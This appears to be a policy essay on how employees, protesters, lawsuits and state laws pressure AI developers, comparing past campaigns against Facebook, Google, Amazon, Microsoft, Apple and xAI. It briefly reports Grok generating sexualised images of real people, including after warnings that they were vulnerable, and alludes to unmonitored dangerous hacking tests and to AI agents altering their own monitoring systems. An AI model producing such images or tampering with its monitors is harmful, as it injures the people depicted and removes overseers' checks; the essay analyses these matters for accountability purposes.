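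News that David Robinson had left OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach whose failures become more dangerous as the technology improves. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

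A company can't easily concede a change of culture, because nobody can check on a given date whether it has happened. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson also wanted developers to run like nuclear plants, and American nuclear plants have government inspectors permanently on site. Campaigners could ask OpenAI for the nearest equivalent, which is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive proposed this kind of arrangement in September.

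### Whether leaving helps

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning underlies today's models, asks employees of AI companies who put safety first to leave. In *Bengio*, an open letter to the researchers he trained, Bengio (2026) accepts that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough. He has an interest in their leaving because he is recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that had just won more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

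In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against safety-minded staff quitting. He thinks a global pause would be best but may never come. In that case, he thinks the best hope is for careful companies to be ahead and to spend their lead on safety research just before superintelligence arrives, which would require good safety teams. Staff who quit, he argues, give up that fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or none at all.

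The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses its best internal critics. But the possibility of their leaving makes managers listen while they are still there, so threatening to leave can achieve more than leaving.

OpenAI's staff won Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave, and those who opposed Brockman's donations also got their way without resigning. But in interviews that Huxiu summarises, people complained that leaders listened attentively, promised changes and did nothing.

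Staff could make the threat more precise by promising to leave together if the company crossed a stated line, such as running a dangerous hacking test without monitors. About a tenth of Anthropic's workforce signed "Pacing the Frontier". If the same share of its researchers left and nobody replaced them, a year's progress would take nearly six weeks longer. But signing a mild statement is much easier than giving up a job, so far fewer people would pledge to resign.

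Where departing employees go also matters. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, which had just investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. Other former employees have founded auditing groups. A critic who becomes an auditor loses daily influence but may gain the power to publish what companies get wrong. One who leaves the field, as Coxon planned to, has mainly the attention the resignation attracts.

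AI that does research could reduce the effect of researchers leaving. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays per human workday for August. At that ratio, losing 5% of researchers would cut total effort by only about 1.2% if the agents carried on without them, and a year's work would take less than five extra days. If each agent needs a person to direct it, total effort would still fall by the full 5%.

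According to Huxiu, researchers still supply many of the ideas and directions, so the threat to leave still gives them leverage. They will have less if Coxon is right about the next generation of models, so employees who want a binding commitment, such as permanent outside inspectors, have a reason to ask for it now.

### Marches and hunger strikes

Protests outside AI developers' offices have grown since the small QuitGPT gathering in March 2026. On 11 July, hundreds marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026).

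In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days, and Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Google to promise to stop releasing frontier models if its rivals did the same, so Google could have kept releasing them until its rivals agreed. Google made no such promise. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December.

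None of these protests has led a developer to announce a change in its safety practices. They cost the companies almost nothing directly, and Anthropic's shares reached a record the day after Callender's tenth day without food. Their most likely route to influence is the one that worked in Germany, where scientists cared what their neighbours and children's teachers thought of them. Anthropic's staff may feel this social pressure more strongly, since some of them already share the protesters' fears. But a protest that denounces all employees could unite them against the protesters.

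### Data centres and state laws

The closest parallel to Hoechst's delayed plant is a data centre that can't get planning permission. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That August the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project, but its developer carried on with a redesigned version outside the city's control.

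In November 2025 two Democrats each won about 60% of the vote for seats on Georgia's utility commission, after a campaign about electricity bills in which data centres were a major issue. Concern about data centres crossed party lines as the 2026 elections approached. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new ones, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted local governments to be able to refuse them. But AI alone did not clearly decide the summer 2026 races.

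Companies have already made concessions to this opposition. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and Anthropic made a similar promise in February. The cost of keeping these promises is limited, like that of switching to cage-free eggs. The promises also do nothing for AI safety, so a company can satisfy the neighbours and leave safety campaigners without their allies. If it can't satisfy the neighbours, it can often build elsewhere, as Hoechst did. OpenAI already plans a site in the United Arab Emirates.

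State safety laws help campaigners more directly. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities. These employees can therefore take evidence of a dangerous practice to an official with legal power over the company, without first resigning or talking to a journalist. The law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours.

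### What the lawsuits allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

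California's suit, filed on 16 November, is closer to the concerns of safety campaigners. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's finding that its current monitoring would have given early warning could help the state, though it doesn't prove that managers should have foreseen the attack.

The most ambitious case began four days earlier, when Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). The groups want to stop the companies from developing advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, and they quote the executives' own warnings about the danger.

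By early December no court had decided whether any of these allegations were true. The nonprofits face the hardest task, because American courts usually expect plaintiffs to show an injury of their own and hesitate to stop an activity over a disaster that hasn't happened. Executives' warnings help show that the danger was foreseeable, and Anthropic's prospectus could too. If plaintiffs start winning cases with such quotations, lawyers will tell executives to say less, which is what Johnston feared.

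Companies often change before a court rules. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, announced that October that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations while it faced similar suits. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the suits were only part of the cause. Both changes were specific and affordable, and the plaintiffs could point to a particular person who had been harmed.

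California's case has an identifiable victim, Hugging Face. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the state's lawyers can demand internal records about which tests OpenAI did and did not monitor, and who decided.

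## What campaigns against large technology platforms achieved

Lawsuits against AI developers have produced few rulings, but campaigners have pressed large technology companies since before frontier AI was a business. These companies resemble AI developers much more than egg producers do. They are enormous, each has few serious rivals, and founders control some of them. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI also train AI models.

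Facebook, Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and xAI have each faced heavy pressure over a specific practice since 2018. A demand is separable if the company can meet it by dropping one use, customer or feature without changing the rest of its business. If companies grant separable demands and refuse the others, campaigners can predict which demands on AI developers might succeed.

### Facebook's advertisers

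In June 2020, weeks after the police killing of George Floyd, a coalition of civil rights and internet safety groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. The campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, aimed to stop Facebook from earning advertising revenue from misinformation and harmful content. Its organisers had already tried talking to the company without success, according to Fortune (2020).

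Hsu and Lutz (2020) reported in *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* that more than 1,000 of Facebook's more than 9 million advertisers publicly joined the July boycott. The 100 biggest spenders cut their spending that month by 12%, or about $30 million. Facebook's revenue for that quarter was $21.5 billion, 22% more than a year earlier, so the cut cost it about 0.14% of revenue. This leaves out smaller advertisers, but a loss five times as large would still have been under 1%. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough".

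Facebook's shares fell 8.3% on 26 June, the day the consumer goods company Unilever said it would stop advertising on the platform, and recovered within two weeks. Zuckerberg announced a wider ban on hateful advertisements, also on 26 June. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thought the boycott had no doubt helped cause the change, but the organisers quickly asked for more.

Facebook executives met the organisers of Stop Hate for Profit in July, but KQED reported that the campaign got little more than a video call. The campaign nevertheless lists several concessions, including a senior civil rights post, a team to study racial bias in Facebook's algorithms, and the release of a long-delayed civil rights audit. Many advertisers returned before Facebook had carried out its promises, according to Gizmodo.

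None of the concessions changed how Facebook made money. Almost all its revenue came from advertisements next to whatever kept people scrolling, so a serious attempt to stop profiting from harmful posts would have affected the whole business. In Luders's scheme, which sorts targets by the cost of refusing and the cost of conceding, Facebook was a resister on the main demand and an accommodator on the small ones. Some concessions did not last. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme.

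### Dropping one customer

Google's staff won much more from their employer in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. Google told staff the contract was worth $9 million, an amount its parent company earned every 35 minutes that year. But some in its sales team had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

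Google let its Maven contract expire and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technology that undermines human rights, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). Google was an accommodator because it stood to lose little revenue and could not easily replace AI researchers. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

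In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, far more than its Project Maven contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. Military demand for AI kept growing, while the employees whose protests had led to those principles lost influence. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The Verge reports that some employees thought Maven and Nimbus both violated the company's principles.

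On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section of its principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had been in place for six years and eight months. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that democracies should lead in AI development. The change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration, according to *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Fortune, 2025).

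Amazon's concession was smaller and has lasted better. Civil liberties groups began asking the company in 2018 to stop selling Rekognition, its face-matching software, to the police, and Amazon refused for two years. Then, 16 days after Floyd's death, it halted police use for one year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Congress wrote none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice, according to The Star's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021), which had led the campaign, replied that police use was as much of a threat as it had been a year earlier.

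The halt cost Amazon almost nothing. One of its first police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had paid a few dollars a month. Microsoft and IBM stopped selling similar software to the police at about the same time, so none of the three lost customers to the others. But most police departments bought from lesser-known firms, as Pisani reported, so the halt probably changed police practice less than the announcements suggested. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had started a project using Rekognition. Amazon answered that the halt covered only face matching and that it had not relaxed the halt.

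Protesters wanted Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, and the company granted the smaller part of that demand. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. That month, Microsoft workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the company's headquarters. Microsoft fired some protesters and police arrested others, a dozen employees in all, according to The New Arab.

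On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled cloud storage and AI services for one unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explained that the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians anywhere and that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. He thanked The Guardian and wrote that many employees cared about the subject, but he did not mention the protests. Staff pressure may still have determined how quickly Microsoft acted.

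By then the unit had probably moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre. The move seems to have happened within days of the article, and the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Amazon did not comment.

Microsoft finished its wider review in June 2026 and promised stronger human rights governance (Nagraj, 2026, *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use*). The changes include stricter checks on contracts with security agencies around the world and new channels for staff to report concerns (אדלסון, 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*). These rules could matter more than the original cut because they will also apply to the next military customer. The protesters' main demand remains unmet, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest,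 organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### Apple between two campaigns

Apple announced in August 2021 that it would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a database of known child abuse images. Its software would turn each photo into a short code and compare the codes, so nobody would look at a customer's pictures unless there were matches. Apple would then have a person review the matches and report the customer, according to Fortune (2021).

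Privacy groups feared that governments would make Apple search for other things, such as political material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined more than 90 organisations in a letter to Apple's chief executive, and nearly 60,000 people signed petitions. Campaigners also protested outside Apple's shops and flew a plane over its headquarters during a product launch. Apple's advertisements had called privacy "a fundamental human right", and campaigners could quote this as a promise.

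Apple postponed the plan on 3 September, less than a month after announcing it. The plane can't have been the reason, because it flew at the launch 11 days later. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. It gave up little by conceding, since it had not yet switched the scanning on and no customer was paying for it. Apple accommodated the campaign and has kept to its decision for four years.

Its decision provoked a campaign from the other side. In August 2023 the Heat Initiative, a new group that is now one of the nonprofits suing AI developers over bioweapons and cyberattacks, asked Apple to "detect, report, and remove" child abuse images from iCloud, MacTech (2023) reported. Apple refused. Its director of user privacy replied that scanning could not work without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users", according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*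 (2023). He pointed instead to a feature that warns children about messages containing nudity.

Three years later, Apple has not given in to the campaign. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit against Apple by two abuse victims, citing Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. She said no law requires companies to look for images of child sexual abuse and that only legislators could fix the problem, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). West Virginia's attorney general is also suing Apple.

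That September, Heat Initiative (2026) reported that Apple made fewer than 300 reports of child sexual abuse to the American clearing house in 2025, while Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made more than a million. People share images far more widely on Meta's and TikTok's social networks than in private storage, but that can't explain a gap of several thousand times.

The group also estimated that Apple had earned about $150 million over five years from customers in the United States, Britain and Australia who store these images. It started from surveys of how many men admit to viewing such material, and assumed that everyone who keeps it in cloud storage and pays for iCloud keeps it in iCloud. The estimate is therefore very rough, but even if it is right, $30 million a year is less than 0.01% of Apple's revenue, so the money is clearly not why Apple refuses to scan. Scanning would require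 Apple to break its best-known promise to customers and explain to every government why it could scan for one kind of image but not another.

### Grok and the governments

Late in 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The French nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images made by Grok and found that more than half showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% of the people appeared to be minors, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child abuse images on X.

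Governments applied most of the pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January.

xAI, which makes Grok, gave ground in stages. It first restricted the image tools to paying subscribers, which critics described as "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing real people into revealing clothing. It blocked users from generating new images of real people in such clothing only in places where the law forbids them. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X promised safety measures, according to ContentAsia's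 *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok on photos of themselves. Between 14 and 16 January it fulfilled 45 of 55 requests for sexualised images, in 31 of those cases after the reporter had warned that the person was vulnerable, according to dev.ua. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the flood of images on Grok's public account had stopped but that the chatbot still produced them in private. In June WIRED found explicit fakes of famous women on Grok's platform, and xAI removed them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

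Blocking these requests should have been easy. Reuters gave much the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. But xAI had advertised a "Spicy Mode", and Vergnolle argues that the company either removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value". Internal documents suggest that the team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025.

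xAI behaved like a vacillator. It conceded where a government could shut it out and held back elsewhere. It was quickest when the request was narrow and the person asking had legal power. Ofcom noticed that accounts that had not proved their age could still see some pornography on X, and the company fixed this immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The regulator can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom's inquiry into illegal content was still open in October, and the European Commission had not finished its own by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

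### Which demands companies granted

The six companies faced nine main demands:

| Demand | Position in Luders's scheme | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: stop earning money from harmful content | Resister | Refused, with small concessions and a partial retreat in 2025 |
| Google: drop Project Maven | Accommodator | Granted, but Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Google: drop Project Nimbus | Resister | Refused |
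| Amazon: stop police use of face matching | Accommodator | Granted, and in force when Amazon last commented in 2024 |
| Apple: drop photo scanning | Accommodator | Granted and kept |
| Apple: bring scanning back | Resister | Refused |
| Microsoft: cut off the surveillance unit | Accommodator | Granted and kept |
| Microsoft: end all work for the Israeli military | Resister | Refused |
| xAI: stop sexualised images of real people | Vacillator | Partly granted |

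All of these demands except the one on Facebook were separable. The companies granted four of the eight, and xAI granted part of another. No company agreed to change its core business, but only Facebook faced a demand to do so. The table suggests that companies usually grant only separable demands, and that they don't grant all of those.

Lost revenue does not explain why companies refused the three separable demands. The $1.2 billion Nimbus contract, which Google shares with Amazon, is worth less than half a percent of the 2021 revenue of Google's parent company. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft's three-year contract with the Israeli defence ministry was worth $133 million, or about $44 million a year, which is less than Microsoft's average revenue over two hours.

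A better explanation is that companies consider what else they would have to give up for the same reason. Microsoft could cut off one military unit under its existing rule against mass surveillance. Ending all work for a national army because of how it fights would invite the same demand about every other army, including the American one. Apple could drop its scanning plan before carrying it out, but reviving the plan would weaken its argument against every government that wants access to customers' messages.

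Google's weapons pledge fits this explanation because it is the one case where a company announced a broad principle along with a narrow concession. Google could give up Maven without changing the rest of its business, but the pledge ruled out a whole market, and Google abandoned it once that market became valuable.

These assignments to Luders's cells are weaker evidence than they look. Contract values independently measure some concession costs, but for Apple and xAI an observer has to infer the costs largely from how the companies behaved, which makes it too easy to fit the scheme to the outcomes. The cases are also famous, and campaigns that nobody noticed probably failed more often.

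Events outside the campaigners' control also determined when the companies acted. Amazon ignored its critics for two years, then conceded within 16 days of a killing that led millions of people to protest. Groups had been asking Amazon for a specific change since 2018, so they had a demand ready when its managers wanted something to announce. Microsoft acted 50 days after one newspaper article.

Founder control may matter as well. The three companies whose concessions have held, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, have no controlling founder. Meta and Google, whose founders hold most of the votes, withdrew some of their concessions, and Musk's xAI met only some of its critics' demands. With six companies this could easily be coincidence, but it is discouraging for campaigns against founder-controlled AI developers.

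### Where AI developers differ

Slowing frontier development is the campaign demand that is hardest to separate from a company's main business. Facebook could have removed some harmful posts and kept selling advertisements beside the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except access to their models, so they would have no other business to rely on during a long halt.

AI developers can also grant demands about one use or one customer without changing the rest of their business. During the QuitGPT boycott, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon for extra safeguards and kept the contract. But after such concessions, the activity often continues with other suppliers. Other contractors took on Maven, the Israeli unit planned to move to Amazon, and police departments could keep buying from smaller firms. The demands companies grant most easily may therefore do the least to reduce the activity.

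If a developer agreed to monitor its own dangerous tests, little of the risky activity would move to competitors, and the company would be committing to little beyond the tests. None of the platform campaigns asked for quite this. The closest example is Microsoft's promise of stricter checks after its review, which it made in addition to a concession about one customer.

Limits on particular uses are also harder to enforce on a general-purpose model than on older software. Amazon could withdraw one function from one type of customer. A frontier model has no separate component for undressing people in images or writing computer viruses, so its developer has to rely on refusal training and filters, which make mistakes. Grok's failures came mostly from lack of effort, as its rivals' refusals show. But even a careful developer has to keep testing whether a limit works, and campaigners would need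 to demand both the limit and the test results.

Misuse by business customers is also hard to detect because their data is private. Microsoft did not look at the Israeli unit's files, and Smith wrote that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. A developer that promises its customers the same privacy may not know that one of them is breaking its rules. Campaigners would then depend on a whistleblower inside the customer's organisation, or on a reporter who could find one.

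Whether a line of work is separable can also change quickly. Military work was marginal for Google in 2018 and attractive by 2025. A similar change is under way in AI developers' own research, where AI agents already do much of the work. A developer could still bar agents from a few sensitive jobs, such as altering the systems that monitor them, and lose little. It will lose more from such a limit as staff hand over more of that work, so campaigners have a better chance of winning the limit now than in a year.

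The form of the promise would also matter. Google removed its weapons pledge by editing a web page, but a developer that dropped a limit from its SB 53 safety framework would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
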